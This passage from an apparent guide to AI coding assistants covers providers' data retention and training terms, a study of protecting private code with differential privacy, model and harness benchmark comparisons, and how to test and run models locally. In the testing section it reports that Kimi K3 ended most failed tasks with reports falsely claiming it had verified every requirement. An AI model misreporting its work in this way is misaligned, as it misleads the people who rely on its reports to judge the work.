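Anthropic's consumer terms changed in the same direction as GitHub's, but earlier. Since 28 August 2025 the company has trained on chats and coding sessions from its Free, Pro and Max plans, including work in Claude Code, unless the user opts out, according to BAA Atlas' *Does Claude train on your data?*. For Claude Code, Anthropic's *How long do you store my data?* gives a storage limit of five years for users who allow training and 30 days for those who refuse.

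Even if a user refuses to allow training, Anthropic can keep the text of a session for up to two years and its safety scores for up to seven if automated systems flag the session as a violation. Anthropic's *Is my data used for model training?* explains that the company may also use flagged conversations to train models for its safety team. A user who allows training and later changes their mind cannot remove their data from a model that has already been trained on it.

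OpenAI also lets ChatGPT users choose whether it may use their chats to improve its models. The table compares these consumer plans with business access.

| Service and plan | How long the provider keeps code | Training on code | Date of terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copilot Free, Pro, Pro+ | Varies, up to five years | Yes, unless the user opts out | April 2026 |
| Copilot Business, Enterprise | Depends on the customer's agreement | No | April 2026 |
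| Cursor, Privacy Mode on | Temporary copies; longer for flagged conversations | No | September 2026 |
| Cursor, Privacy Mode off | May store it; no period stated | Yes | September 2026 |
| Claude Free, Pro, Max, training allowed | Up to five years | Yes | May 2026 |
| Claude Free, Pro, Max, training refused | 30 days; longer if flagged | Only flagged sessions, for safety models | May 2026 |
| Claude Team, Enterprise, API | 30 days, or none by agreement | No, unless the customer opts in | May 2026 |
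| Claude Fable models, business access | At least 30 days, with a temporary exception | No, unless the customer opts in | November 2026 |
| ChatGPT, consumer | Users can delete conversations | The user decides | – |
| OpenAI models, approved businesses with zero retention | Not stored | Nothing kept to train on | August 2026 |

Code sent to an open-weight model goes to the company hosting it, which may not be the model's developer, so the terms vary by host. They can also differ at a single host, depending on how the user gets access. Under the terms on Cursor's page in June, the hosts Baseten, Together AI and Fireworks could temporarily store requests to improve the performance of their service if the user had turned Privacy Mode off. Someone who buys access directly from one of these hosts has a separate contract, which Cursor's setting doesn't affect.

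A router adds another company, which passes each request to one of several hosts, often chosen by price or availability. Two requests from the same task can go to different hosts, and since each request normally carries the whole conversation, both hosts receive nearly all of it. The developer is then only as well protected as the weakest of those hosts' terms. It is safer to restrict the router to hosts whose terms the developer has read.

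A developer who uses a free model through an open client should look for the terms of that specific model. In the table, providers train on code by default only under free and individual plans, and a service such as OpenCode Zen, which the OpenCode project runs, can have separate terms for each model it offers.

### The 2025 privacy scorecard

It would be convenient to have one privacy score for each assistant. AL-Maamari (2025), in *Can You Trust Your Copilot?*, produced such scores for five proprietary services, using policies, business agreements, technical documents and outside audits from mid-2025. Each service received 0, 1 or 2 points on each of 14 criteria. A legal expert and a data protection officer reviewed the criteria and set the weights of three categories:

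- technical safeguards, such as encryption, outside audits and the removal of secrets from prompts: 42.5 per cent
- data governance and legal compliance, including consent to training: 32.5 per cent
- transparency and user control, including clear retention periods: 25 per cent

Google Gemini scored highest, with 89.25 points out of 100, followed by Claude (81.88), GitHub Copilot (78.75), Amazon Q Developer (72.38) and OpenAI's GPT models (68). Four of the five left it to users to keep passwords and other secrets out of their prompts.

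The total hides the question many developers care about most. The governance category has five criteria, so its maximum is 10 points. If they count equally, a service that fails completely on consent to training loses only

32.5 × 2/10 = 6.5

points out of 100. This is how Gemini could come first although, by AL-Maamari's reading, Google trained on consumer data unless users opted out. The study also gives each company a single score drawn from both consumer and business documents, while the table above shows that the plan can matter more than the company.

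Some of the findings went out of date quickly. AL-Maamari recommended Claude because it was the only service that asked for consent before training, but Anthropic switched to training by default that August. If Claude had full points for consent, losing those points would cut its score to about 75.4, below Copilot's. The study also listed Copilot among the services that trained by default, which conflicts with Classmethod's *I checked the settings since interaction data from GitHub Copilot Free/Pro/Pro+* (2026). Classmethod reports that GitHub had previously ruled out training on data from any plan. GitHub's April change made the study's description correct for individual plans. The advice to prefer business plans still holds for training, but a business plan no longer guarantees access to zero retention for every model.

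AL-Maamari acknowledges that policies change and that one researcher's reading of vague wording can be biased. The study scored providers' promises but did not test their software, and it included no open-source assistants.

### How training can expose private code

Training can reveal code to outsiders even if no employee reads it, because language models sometimes memorise parts of their training data and repeat them word for word. *Protecting Private Code in IDE Autocomplete using Differential Privacy* (Grigorenko, Stanojević and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work in which researchers extracted valid credentials from code-completion tools. The paper's own experiment, at JetBrains, tested membership inference, a more modest attack in which someone who already has a piece of code tries to find out whether the model trained on it. A model tends to predict code it has seen with unusual confidence,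 so the attacker submits the snippet and checks the model's confidence scores. A rival could use this to confirm that a company's products contain a certain vulnerable function.

The researchers further trained Mellum, a completion model with 4 billion parameters, on JetBrains' private code in the programming language Kotlin. They measured the attack by its AUC, which is the probability that the attacker gives a higher score to a random training snippet than to a random unseen one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect attack gives 1. The attack reached 0.901 against the ordinarily trained model.

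The defence was differential privacy, which limits how much any single training example can affect the result. Take two datasets, *D* and *D*′, that differ in one example. A training procedure *M* is differentially private if, for every set *S* of possible results,

P(*M*(*D*) ∈ *S*) ≤ e^ε · P(*M*(*D*′) ∈ *S*) + δ.

A small ε means that adding or removing one example barely changes the probabilities. The term δ is a small allowance for cases where the guarantee fails. To provide this guarantee, the training program calculates separately how each example would change the model and scales down any change above a set limit. It then averages the changes and adds random noise before updating the model.

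With this method, the attack's AUC fell to 0.606. In the quality results below, ChrF++ measures overlap with the correct code, the judge score is another language model's rating, and the line-match score is higher for long runs of correct lines.

| Model | Private examples | ChrF++ | Judge score | Line-match score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before private training | None | 69.3 | 0.676 | 0.532 |
| Ordinary training | 8 million | 75.3 | 0.753 | 0.643 |
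| Differentially private training | 80,000 | 74.8 | 0.730 | 0.613 |

The private model kept about 92 per cent of the improvement in ChrF++, 70 per cent in the judge score and 73 per cent in the line-match score. Grigorenko and colleagues call its losses statistically insignificant, but the gaps in the judge and line-match scores are several times larger than the errors they report.

The private model also trained on only a hundredth of the data. Without an ordinary model trained on the same 80,000 examples, it is unclear how much of the protection, or of the lost quality, came from differential privacy. The formal guarantee is also weak. The final ε was about 30, and e^30 is roughly 10 trillion, so the evidence for protection comes almost entirely from the researchers' own attack. A stronger attack might do better. The guarantee also applies to single examples, so a password that appears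 in many files would have less protection.

JetBrains built the model for research and did not release it in a product. A developer who reads "we may train on your data" in a provider's terms therefore cannot assume any such defence. GitHub mentions filtering sensitive data and removing identifying details, which is useful but offers no comparable mathematical guarantee.

### One repository under three contracts

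If a developer uses a Claude Opus model on her employer's private repository, the ordinary terms apply, because Opus models are not on Anthropic's list of covered models.

An employee could sign in to Claude Code with her own Pro plan. Anthropic's consumer terms would then apply, and her employer would not be a party to the contract. If she has left training on, Anthropic can keep her sessions for up to five years and train on code that she doesn't own. If she has turned it off, Anthropic normally keeps them for 30 days, but her employer cannot enforce that choice.

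When a developer uses her employer's Enterprise plan, Anthropic's commercial terms and the employer's own agreement apply, whatever her personal settings. Anthropic doesn't train on the code unless an administrator opts in. It deletes the code after 30 days, or doesn't store it at all if the employer has arranged zero data retention.

She could also use OpenCode with an access key from Anthropic. The commercial terms cover API access too, so the 30-day period and the rule against training without permission apply even if she works alone. But the customer is whoever opened the API account, so if she bought the key with her own card, her employer's zero-retention agreement does not cover it.

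A developer who switches from Claude Code to OpenCode but keeps using her Anthropic API key no longer runs Anthropic's client or sends its telemetry. Anthropic still receives every file the model reads, and its terms still govern what happens to those files. Entering the same key in Cursor would add a second company's terms, because Cursor routes requests through its own servers even when customers bring their own keys. To avoid a model provider's terms altogether, she would have to run a model locally.

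### The order in which to read the documents

It saves time to start with the account, because it determines which of a provider's many documents apply.

1. Find out which plan the account is on and who the customer is. For an own key, check who opened the account.
2. Read the contract for that plan. For a business this means the customer agreement and the data processing agreement, and for an individual the consumer terms and privacy policy. An employee who starts with Cursor's public privacy policy is reading the wrong document, because it excludes accounts that an employer provides.
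3. Look up the specific model. Anthropic's list of covered models overrides the retention terms that a customer may have had for years.
4. Read the exceptions for features, flagged content and legal orders. A company with zero data retention should compare the list with the features its developers use.
5. Open the account's settings and check the defaults. Do this separately for each personal account, and find out whether an administrator can lock the setting.
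6. List every other company that handles the request, such as a router, a host or a subprocessor (an outside firm that processes data for the provider), and repeat the steps for each one.
7. Save a dated copy of every page, and check for changes when a provider launches a model or changes owner. In August 2025, Anthropic's *Data usage* promised to keep the transcripts that Claude Code users submit as feedback for only 30 days. By September, Anthropic had raised the period for transcripts sent with the `/bug` command to five years.

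## Choosing and testing a model

An open client such as OpenCode lets a developer choose from more models, including open-weight models that closed products don't offer and models that a company has trained further on its own code.

Developers can use different models for different jobs, such as a cheap one for session titles, a strong one for a difficult redesign and a local one for confidential files. Raschka runs Codex with a GPT model and Qwen Code with a local Qwen model side by side on one machine. A downloaded model stays the same until its user replaces it. Raschka points out that when a provider upgrades a hosted model, the new version may solve more problems but break a workflow that relied on the old one.

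This advantage has shrunk, because Copilot and the former Cursor now offer models from several companies, and Copilot accepts customers' own keys. Closed products can also benefit from vendors tuning the harness to particular models, and some vendors train a completion model for a single editor.

A code completion model has to answer in a fraction of a second, fit its code between existing lines, and stop. Cursor trained its own model, Tab, for this. A model that isn't specialised for completion can fail for trivial reasons. In InsiderLLM's *Qwen3-Coder on RTX 3090 and 3060*, Qwen3-Coder-30B solved 61 per cent of HumanEval, a set of short Python exercises, while a general Qwen model solved 84 per cent. The two models tied on a second set of exercises. Two-thirds of the coding model's HumanEval failures were correct code followed by an explanation, which the test program tried to run as code.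 A stop sequence, a piece of text at which the server cuts off the answer, prevents this. The vendor of a closed editor would normally have set one already, but someone who assembles their own setup has to discover the need for it. Open projects can also train completion models, and Zed has published one of its own, Zeta.

### The capability gap in late 2026

Amazon (2026) published one of the broadest recent comparisons on 1 December, when it released its open-weight model Ergo. The table gives its results for five coding tests, in per cent or points out of 100. Asterisks mark results that Amazon took from independent leaderboards, and Amazon ran the other tests itself.

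| Model | AI SWE | DeepSWE | FrontierSWE v2 | Terminal-Bench 4.0 | ProgramBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Closed, current** | | | | | |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 78.7 | 75.2 | 69.9* | 65.2* | 63.5* |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 85.3 | 71.3 | 62.3* | 65.2* | 68.8 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 80.8 | 71.2 | 65.5* | 58.3 | 54.8 |
| **Closed, previous generation** | | | | | |
| GPT-5.5 | 55.3 | 69.2 | 9.3 | 13.1 | 10.1 |
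| Claude Opus 4.8 | 40.8 | 60.1 | 31.2 | 20.8 | 21.7 |
| **Open-weight** | | | | | |
| Ergo | 65.4 | 74.2 | 31.5 | 46.2 | 23.5 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 58.6 | 77.9 | 29.3 | 63.3 | 24.1 |
| GLM 5.3 | 44.3 | 69.5 | 30.2* | 36.9 | 14.8 |
| Inkling 2 Small | 51.3 | 67.3 | 25.9* | 12.9 | 12.2 |

The tests measure different things:

- AI SWE is Amazon's private test, with software tasks from its own businesses. Amazon keeps the tasks out of its training data and counts how many a model solves at the first attempt.
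- DeepSWE and FrontierSWE are public tests of agentic software engineering. DeepSWE also counts tasks solved at the first attempt.
- Terminal-Bench sets hard command-line tasks and gives no partial credit. One task asks for the design of a game-console chip whose video output must match a reference image pixel by pixel.
- ProgramBench gives the agent a working program without its source and asks for a new codebase that behaves the same way, which can take tens of thousands of lines. Amazon's figure is for programs that the agent almost completed.

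Ergo solved 65 per cent of the tasks on AI SWE and Opus 5.5 solved 85 per cent, so Ergo failed more than twice as often. Amazon reports that Ergo averaged 14.3 minutes and $1.41 per task, compared with 21.7 minutes and $1.58 for Kimi K3.1 Pro, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI.

The size of the gap between open and closed models depends on the test. The best closed model leads the best open one by almost 45 points on ProgramBench and by 38 on FrontierSWE. Kimi K3.1 Pro comes within two points of the Claude models on Terminal-Bench and beats all of them on DeepSWE. But DeepSWE may no longer separate strong models well, since GPT-5.5 and GPT-6 Astra are two points apart on it and 56 points apart on FrontierSWE.

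Kimi K3.1 Pro beats Ergo on three of the four public tests but loses to it on Amazon's private test. Buyers outside Amazon have some reason to prefer the public results, because Amazon both built Ergo and chose the private tasks. But companies can train their models for well-known public tests, and a private test guards against that. The two models seem close overall, and the better choice probably depends on the work. Both roughly match or beat the previous generation of closed models on all five tests.

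Two coding tests can rank the same pair of models in opposite orders. In Artificial Analysis' *Thinking Machines Inkling 2 Small* (2026), Inkling 2 Small scored 25 per cent on FrontierCode 2.0, against 11 per cent for Claude Sonnet 5.5 at a medium reasoning setting. On Terminal-Bench, Inkling scored 13 per cent and Sonnet scored 30. The 13 per cent agrees with Amazon's own run, which slightly supports Amazon's figures.

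Few people could run the strongest open-weight models themselves. Amazon's Ergo has 1.1 trillion parameters, according to Caixin's *亚马逊发布1.1万亿参数开源模型 称比Kimi K3更有性价比* (2026), so most users will use it through a hosting company. Models that fit on one workstation have around 30 billion parameters. iFeng's *阿里开源Qwen3.8-27B，270亿参数模型编程能力超越Qwen3.7-Plus* (2026) reports published results in which one of these, Qwen3.8-27B, solved 61.7 per cent of SWE-bench Pro, a set of real bug reports and feature requests. Its predecessor solved 53.5 per cent. Thinking Machines' *Introducing Inkling 2 Mini* (2026) reports a score of 48.2 per cent on DeepSWE v1.1 for a model that runs on a laptop, and says that no open-weight model under 100 billion parameters does better. That score is about 30 points below Kimi K3.1 Pro's, if Amazon used a similar version of the test.

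Independent results also put the small models well behind. Artificial Analysis' *Thinking Machines has released Inkling 2 Mini, an open weights looped transformer* (2026) gives both Inkling 2 Mini and Qwen3.8-27B a score of 20 on its general index. GPT-6 Luna, a low-cost closed model from OpenAI, scored 28. So a developer who moves to a local model may lose quality even compared with a cheap hosted one.

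Small models can still be useful. Microsoft now promotes them for agentic coding on developers' own machines (Meswani, 2026, *Bring Agentic Coding On-Device with Foundry Local*). *Local Qwen isn't a worse Opus, it's a different tool* (Ellis, 2026) gives a more cautious account from a small software company. A local Qwen model paid for its graphics card within two or three months, but Ellis could not trust it to work unsupervised. It got stuck in endless loops and made things up, mostly when quantised (stored with fewer bits per parameter) to fit a consumer card.

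Scores from different sources are hard to compare, even on the same test. *Beyond the Model* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) ran DeepSeek V4 Pro on 300 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, with extended reasoning turned off and each run limited to 250 steps. The model solved about 34 per cent. Qwen3.8-27B is much smaller and scored 61.7 per cent, but in a different setup, so its higher score doesn't show that it is the better model.

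### The same model in different harnesses

The harness can change a score as much as the model does. In *Polar*, the Nvidia paper behind the test that Raschka cites, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ran one small model, Qwen3.5-4B, in four harnesses on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real GitHub issues. A fix counts only if it passes the tests for the reported problem and doesn't break any that passed before. The researchers then trained a separate copy of the model in each harness, rewarding it when its fixes passed.

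| Harness | Before training | After training in that harness |
|---|---|---|
| Codex CLI | 3.8% | 26.4% |
| Claude Code | 29.8% | 34.6% |
| Qwen Code | 34.6% | 35.2% |
| Pi | 34.2% | 40.4% |

The untrained model solved nine times as many problems in Qwen Code as in Codex CLI. Xu and colleagues attribute the poor result in Codex to its unfamiliar format for actions and edits, and the large gain from training supports their explanation. The model could already fix many of these bugs but hadn't learned to work through Codex.

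The table only weakly supports Raschka's view that Qwen models work best in Qwen Code. Before training, Qwen Code led Pi by 0.4 points, or two problems out of 500, and after training Pi led by more than five points.

According to the *KAT-Coder-V2.5 Technical Report* (2026), a model trained in only one harness may learn to rely on that harness's conventions to solve tasks. For example, it may rely on the order in which the harness presents the conversation, and do worse when that order changes. KAT-Coder's developers therefore trained it in several harnesses.

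The performance of larger models also depends on the harness. *Finding the Right Fit* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested five models in four harnesses that accept any model, and also tested Claude Code and Codex CLI with their makers' own models. The figures below are the percentage of 63 Terminal-Bench 4 tasks that each combination solved.

| Model | OpenHands | DeepSeek Harness | Pi | openJiuwen | Claude Code or Codex CLI |
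|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 57.1 | 34.9 | 30.2 | 41.3 | 49.2 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 49.2 | 52.4 | 60.3 | 54.0 | 55.6 |
| GLM-5.3 | 41.3 | 42.9 | 31.7 | 41.3 | – |
| Kimi K3 | 11.1 | 17.5 | 11.1 | 28.6 | – |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 3.2 | 9.5 | 6.3 | 7.9 | – |

The tool used for testing can change which model looks better. Claude beat GPT by five tasks in OpenHands but trailed it by 19 in Pi, where GPT looked twice as good. Each combination of model and tool had one counted run per task, so the five-task lead may be luck, but the 19-task gap is much harder to explain by chance.

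The researchers read the records of individual runs to find out why. In one task from another test, Kimi K3 started the image editor GIMP with a command that left the program waiting for input. Pi sets no time limit on commands, so the run sat idle until the 40-minute deadline and failed. In openJiuwen, the model made the same mistake, but the harness stopped the command after five minutes and returned an error. Kimi K3 then found the cause and completed the task. GPT-6 Astra usually sets its own time limits, which helps explain why it did well in Pi.

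Kimi had a different problem with OpenHands, which ends a run when the model repeats the same failing action. This happened in 55 runs across the three tests, and in 48 of them Kimi was sending an edit request without the text to insert. Kimi didn't make that mistake in openJiuwen, which has separate tools for writing and editing files.

These results weaken the case for a vendor's own harness. Tuning by the vendor can help, but a buyer can't assume that it will. Claude Code was the best harness for Claude on two of the three tests, while Codex CLI was never the best for GPT. DeepSeek's own harness gave its model the best score on Terminal-Bench and the worst on the other two tests. But AgencyBench, a study cited in *Harness-Bench* (2026), found that proprietary models do best in their makers' own tools. In an older leaderboard comparison in *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026),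 GPT-5 did best in Codex CLI, with 49.6 per cent, but Claude Opus 4.6 scored 58.0 per cent in Claude Code and 76.4 per cent in an outside harness.

Hu and colleagues provide the most direct evidence for choosing between an open client and a closed one. They ran the same two models on ProgramBench in OpenCode, which is open, and Claude Code, which is closed. Qwen3.7-Max scored 51.7 in OpenCode and 52.3 in Claude Code, while DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 52.5 and 52.8. These scores are the share of tests that each program passed, so they are not comparable with Amazon's. With these models, the open client performed almost as well as the closed one. However, neither model was made for Claude Code, and a Claude model might have produced a larger difference.

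Hu and colleagues also tried a very simple harness, mini-SWE-agent, which scored 42.9 and 45.1 with the same models. A full harness therefore added seven to nine points when the agent had to write a whole program, but it made less difference for ordinary repairs. On SWE-bench Pro, OpenCode led the simple harness by about 6 points with an older Qwen model, 2.7 with Qwen3.7-Max and 0.6 with DeepSeek V4 Pro.

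A single feature can make a coding assistant perform worse. When Hu and colleagues added a feature that compressed long conversations, Qwen3.7-Max used 54 per cent less input but scored 4.9 points lower on ProgramBench, probably because the compression removed details the model needed later. An open client lets a developer find and change a setting like this.

*Doc2Harness* (2026) cites a benchmark in which changing the harness moved scores by up to 27.4 points, almost as much as changing the model, which moved them by up to 29.4. The ratio will vary with the models and harnesses tested, but the similar size of the two effects is a good reason to choose the model and harness together and to test again after replacing either.

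### The same model at different hosts

The same open-weight model can behave differently from one host to another, because hosts make technical choices that affect its answers. Many quantise the model to save memory. They may also limit how much text it can read or write, and they run software that converts its raw output into tool calls.

In August 2025 Willison described a comparison of many hosts running gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model from OpenAI, on the same competition mathematics problems. Most scored about 93 per cent, but Amazon scored 83 and Microsoft's Azure 80. A Microsoft engineer traced Azure's result to an old version of its serving software, which ignored the requested level of reasoning. A customer would have noticed only that the model seemed less capable than its reputation suggested.

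Model makers sometimes quantise the models they serve, so a host that does the same isn't necessarily offering a worse version. In the tests by Li and colleagues, Moonshot AI served Kimi K3 with 4-bit numbers, and Z.ai served GLM-5.3 with 8-bit numbers. The maker's own service is therefore a better reference point than the highest available precision. A host that uses fewer bits than the maker deserves more suspicion.

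Limits on the length of an answer can end a task early. In Li and colleagues' tests, Pi ended the run when an answer reached the limit, while openJiuwen prompted the model to continue. Of the 100 runs openJiuwen resumed this way, 48 scored above zero. The client can also set a limit. OpenHands limited answers from a custom server to about 16,000 tokens by default, and the researchers raised this to 128,000.

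Errors in tool calls are harder to trace. If a model misplaces a bracket in a tool call, or the host's software converts a correct call badly, the harness receives a request it can't carry out. Cohere's North Mini Code, one of the local models Raschka tested, returned invalid data in one of five small tasks, and the printed error doesn't show whether the model or the serving software was responsible. Running the same request on another host or server program can help identify the cause.

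Unreliable connections also lower scores. Errors in the provider's data stream cut off answers in 25 of Kimi K3's 62 Terminal-Bench runs in the Pi harness, and Li and colleagues counted those runs as failures. Part of Kimi's low score in Pi is therefore due to these errors, and Pi's failure to recover from them, rather than the model's programming ability.

A request is sometimes answered by a different model from the one selected. In four of Li and colleagues' tasks, DeepSeek's service passed image requests to its V4.1 Flash model because the selected model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, cannot read images. To avoid similar substitutions by OpenRouter, the router they used, they fixed each model to its maker's service and turned off automatic switching. These precautions are also advisable when testing any other open-weight model, since two runs of "the same model" may otherwise come from hosts with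 different settings.

### Why impressions are not enough

A trial at METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, gives a reason for caution about choosing between two assistants by having developers try each for a week and asking which was faster. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) describes the trial, in which 16 programmers listed 246 real tasks from projects they had worked on for five years on average. The researchers randomly decided whether AI was allowed for each task. When it was, most of the programmers used Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

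The programmers expected AI to cut their time by 24 per cent. After months of using the tools on code they knew well, they estimated that it had cut their time by 20 per cent, but tasks had actually taken 19 per cent longer with AI.

The 19 per cent figure is out of date, because the models tested are now several generations old. Becker and colleagues warned at the time against applying the result to other settings or later systems. METR started a follow-up in August 2025 and estimated in February 2026 that returning developers took 18 per cent less time with AI, with an uncertainty range from 38 per cent less to 9 per cent more. METR considered this estimate unreliable, because some developers had held back tasks that they didn't want to do without AI. The gap between developers' perceived and measured speed is still relevant, because newer models don't make people better at judging their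 own speed.

### A test on one's own repository

A team can compare models better by testing them on tasks from its own past work. The test sends code to every provider involved, so the team should check the providers' terms first.

1. **Collect the tasks.** Choose at least 30 finished bug fixes and features that resemble the team's normal work. For each one, restore the project to its state just before the change. Set aside the tests that came with the real solution, and confirm that they fail on the old code and pass on the new.

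2. **Hide the answers.** Remove later commits from the copy, because an agent can search the project's history and find the fix. Block the web as well if the repository is public, and prefer tasks from after the model's training data ends. Give the agent the original request, and drop any task whose hidden tests demand something the request never mentioned.

3. **Fix the setups.** Write down the versions of the model and client, the host, the reasoning level and any standing instructions. To learn whether a model is better, keep the harness the same. To choose between two finished products, test each as the team would use it, but don't credit the difference to the model alone.

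4. **Give equal budgets.** Set the same limits on time and money for each task. Limits on steps are less fair, because harnesses pack different amounts of work into a step. With Qwen3.7-Max on SWE-bench Pro, Hu and colleagues recorded 72 tool calls in 37 steps for OpenCode, and 42 in 44 for mini-SWE-agent.

5. **Repeat the runs.** The same setup may solve a task on Monday and fail on Tuesday. Run each task three times in a fresh copy, for example, and count it as solved if at least two runs succeed. Decide this rule in advance. Three runs of 30 tasks are still 30 tasks in the statistics, because runs of the same task tend to succeed or fail together.

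6. **Run the hidden tests and read the failures.** Ignore the agent's own verdict. Li and colleagues examined 45 Terminal-Bench tasks that Kimi K3 had failed in openJiuwen. In 35 of them the agent finished with a report, and every report stated that it had verified all the requirements. Repeat runs that failed because of a broken test environment, by the same rule for both setups. If the host keeps dropping connections, count that against the setup, since the team would suffer from it in daily use.

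7. **Review the code blind.** Code can pass the tests and still be hard to maintain. Remove product names and signatures from the changes, shuffle them, and ask a developer who doesn't know which setup wrote each one whether they would accept it and how long it would take to put right.

Suppose a team does this with 30 tasks, and the first setup solves 20 while the second solves 24. The second's win is less clear than it looks, because both setups solve 18 of the same tasks and fail the same four, and those 22 tasks don't help to separate them. The comparison rests on the other eight, of which the second setup alone solves six and the first alone solves two.

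If the setups were equally good, each of those eight tasks would be as likely to go one way as the other, like a coin toss. There are 2^8 = 256 possible sequences of eight tosses. One has no heads, eight have one and 28 have two. The chance of a split at least as uneven as six to two, in either direction, is therefore

*p* = 2 × (1 + 8 + 28) / 256 ≈ 0.29.

If the two setups were equally good, a gap at least this large would still appear in about 29 per cent of such comparisons, so the second setup's advantage is unproven. Researchers commonly require a figure below 5 per cent. The setups' results differed on only eight tasks, so even a seven-to-one split would give 7 per cent, and one setup would have to win all eight to meet the threshold.

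More tasks would help if the pattern continued. With 60 tasks and a split of twelve to four, *p* would be about 0.08, and with 90 tasks and a split of eighteen to six, about 0.02. The team should choose the number of tasks in advance, because adding a few at a time until the result looks convincing makes a false win more likely. Comparing many setups and reporting only the best has the same effect.

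The setups may differ in quality even though the test did not prove it. A rough 95 per cent range for the 13-point gap runs from about 5 points in the first setup's favour to 31 points in the second's. If the first setup is cheaper or keeps the code on site, the team could reasonably choose it and accept that quality may be somewhat lower. If the two are otherwise alike, the second is probably the better choice.

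## Running a model on your own hardware

A team that keeps its code on site has to fit the model into memory, keep it fast enough to use, and find the fault when a session breaks down, all of which a hosting company would otherwise do. The team can work out in advance, with simple arithmetic, whether a machine can run a given model and roughly how fast.

### Memory

A model runs at a useful speed only if it fits in memory that the graphics processor (GPU) can reach directly. On most desktop PCs this is the graphics card's own memory, while recent Macs share nearly all their main memory with the GPU. Böckeler (2026) reports in *Viability of local models for coding* that a model too large for this memory either crashes or becomes unusably slow.

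The weights take up

parameters × bits per parameter / 8

bytes, so 32 billion parameters at 4 bits each need 16 GB.

The conversation needs memory too. For every token, the model's attention layers compute two lists of numbers, called a key and a value, which they use again for each later token. The serving program stores these in a key-value cache. Each token adds

2 × layers × key-value heads × head size × bytes per number

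where a head is one of several units in a layer that work in parallel, and the head size is the length of its lists. With 64 layers, 8 heads, a head size of 128 and 2 bytes per number, each token takes 262,144 bytes, or 256 KiB. A conversation of 65,536 tokens then takes 16 GiB (a GiB is about 7 per cent more than a GB), roughly as much as the weights.

Newer models need much less. Qwen, the Alibaba team behind Qwen3.8-27B, lists 64 layers for it, but only 16 of them keep a cache that grows with the conversation. Those layers have 4 key-value heads with a head size of 256, so each token takes

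2 × 16 × 4 × 256 × 2 = 65,536 bytes, or 64 KiB.

| | 32-billion example | Qwen3.8-27B |
|---|---|---|
| Weights at 4 bits, by the formula | 16 GB | 13.5 GB |
| Cache per token | 256 KiB | 64 KiB |
| Cache for 65,536 tokens | 16 GiB | 4 GiB |
| Cache for 262,144 tokens | 64 GiB | 16 GiB |

Real "4-bit" files are larger than the formula predicts because they keep some sensitive parts of the model at higher precision and store scaling factors. Meswani reports that the 4-bit copy of Qwen3.8-27B takes about 18 GB in Microsoft's Foundry Local. A 4 GiB cache brings the total to about 22 GB, which is consistent with Meswani's limit of 64K tokens on a 24 GB card.

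A measurement of the previous version, Qwen3.6-27B, supports this calculation. Hessling loaded a 19 GB copy with room for 65,536 tokens and halved the cache's size by storing it at 8 bits per number. Memory use on the card was 22.1 GB, about 3 GB more than the file. If the two versions have the same layers, the cache takes up a little over 2 GB of the extra 3 GB, and the program's working memory takes up most of the rest.

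With an 8-bit cache, a 32 GB card can only just hold Qwen3.8-27B's full context window of 262,144 tokens. In the tests on FriendliAI's *Qwen3.8 27B NVFP4*, the full window fitted when the serving program could use 97 per cent of the card's memory. At 90 per cent, the limit was about 205,000 tokens.

Quantising to 4 bits seems to reduce accuracy only slightly on short questions. *Qwen3.8-27B-MixedInt4-AutoRound*, a post on Nvidia's developer forum, reports a loss of 0.57 percentage points on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam of general knowledge. A coding session is a harder test because an early mistake can affect dozens of later steps, which may explain Ellis's trouble with quantised models. Quantising much further does obvious damage, and TerminalBytes' *Run Qwen3.8 27B locally* (2026) describes the effect of a 1-bit version as "brain damage".

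### Writing and reading speed

A model writes one token at a time, and for each one the GPU has to read all the weights in use from memory. The memory's bandwidth, the amount of data it can deliver per second, therefore sets a limit:

tokens per second ≤ bandwidth / weights read per token.

With a memory bandwidth of 1,000 GB/s, a model with 16 GB of weights can generate at most about 62 tokens a second. Böckeler's two MacBooks have about 300 GB/s, which limits a 17 GB model to 18 tokens a second. Nvidia's RTX 5090 card has about 1,790 GB/s, so the limit for Hessling's 19 GB model file was 94 tokens a second, and the measured average was 55. Reading the cache and doing the calculations also take time, which explains some of the difference.

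Speculative decoding can exceed this limit. A small "drafter" model predicts the next few tokens, and the main model checks them all in one pass over its weights. The model page *Qwen3.8 27B NVFP4* reports that a drafter raised the speed on an RTX 5090 from about 81 to 156 tokens a second without changing the output.

Mixture-of-experts models are faster because they use only some of their parameters for each token. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B uses about 3 billion of its 35 billion. At 5 bits each, the GPU reads about 1.9 GB per token, which would raise the limit on a laptop with 300 GB/s of memory bandwidth to nearly 160 tokens a second. The real gain is smaller. In InsiderLLM's tests, a model with 3.3 billion active parameters wrote about five times as fast as a 27-billion-parameter model that uses all of its parameters, while the formula predicts about eight times.

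Mixture-of-experts models run faster than ordinary models of the same size but don't use less memory, because they may use any of their parameters to generate the next token. Böckeler's copy of Qwen3.6-35B-A3B took 22 GB, about what the formula gives for all 35 billion parameters, although she writes that a mixture-of-experts model needs significantly less memory than an ordinary one of the same size.

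Inkling 2 Mini, released on 20 November 2026, combines this design with repeated layers. According to KIberblick's *Inkling 2 Mini* (2026), it has 26.4 billion parameters, of which 3.4 billion are active for each token. Because the model runs its middle layers three times, it does about as much work per token as a model with 5.4 billion active parameters. The extra passes slow down each token, but the developers designed the model to reach an answer in fewer tokens.

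The speed of reading a prompt depends instead on the GPU's computing power. The whole prompt is available at the start, so the GPU can load some weights once and apply them to many tokens. Each token takes about two operations per parameter, or 54 billion for a 27-billion-parameter model. A GPU that sustains 100 trillion operations a second would read about 1,850 tokens a second, so a 100,000-token prompt would take 54 seconds. Long prompts take longer than this estimate because attention layers also compare each token with those before it. According to FriendliAI's page, reading takes up most of the wait for the first word when a prompt is longer than a few thousand tokens.

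### Laptop, workstation or shared server

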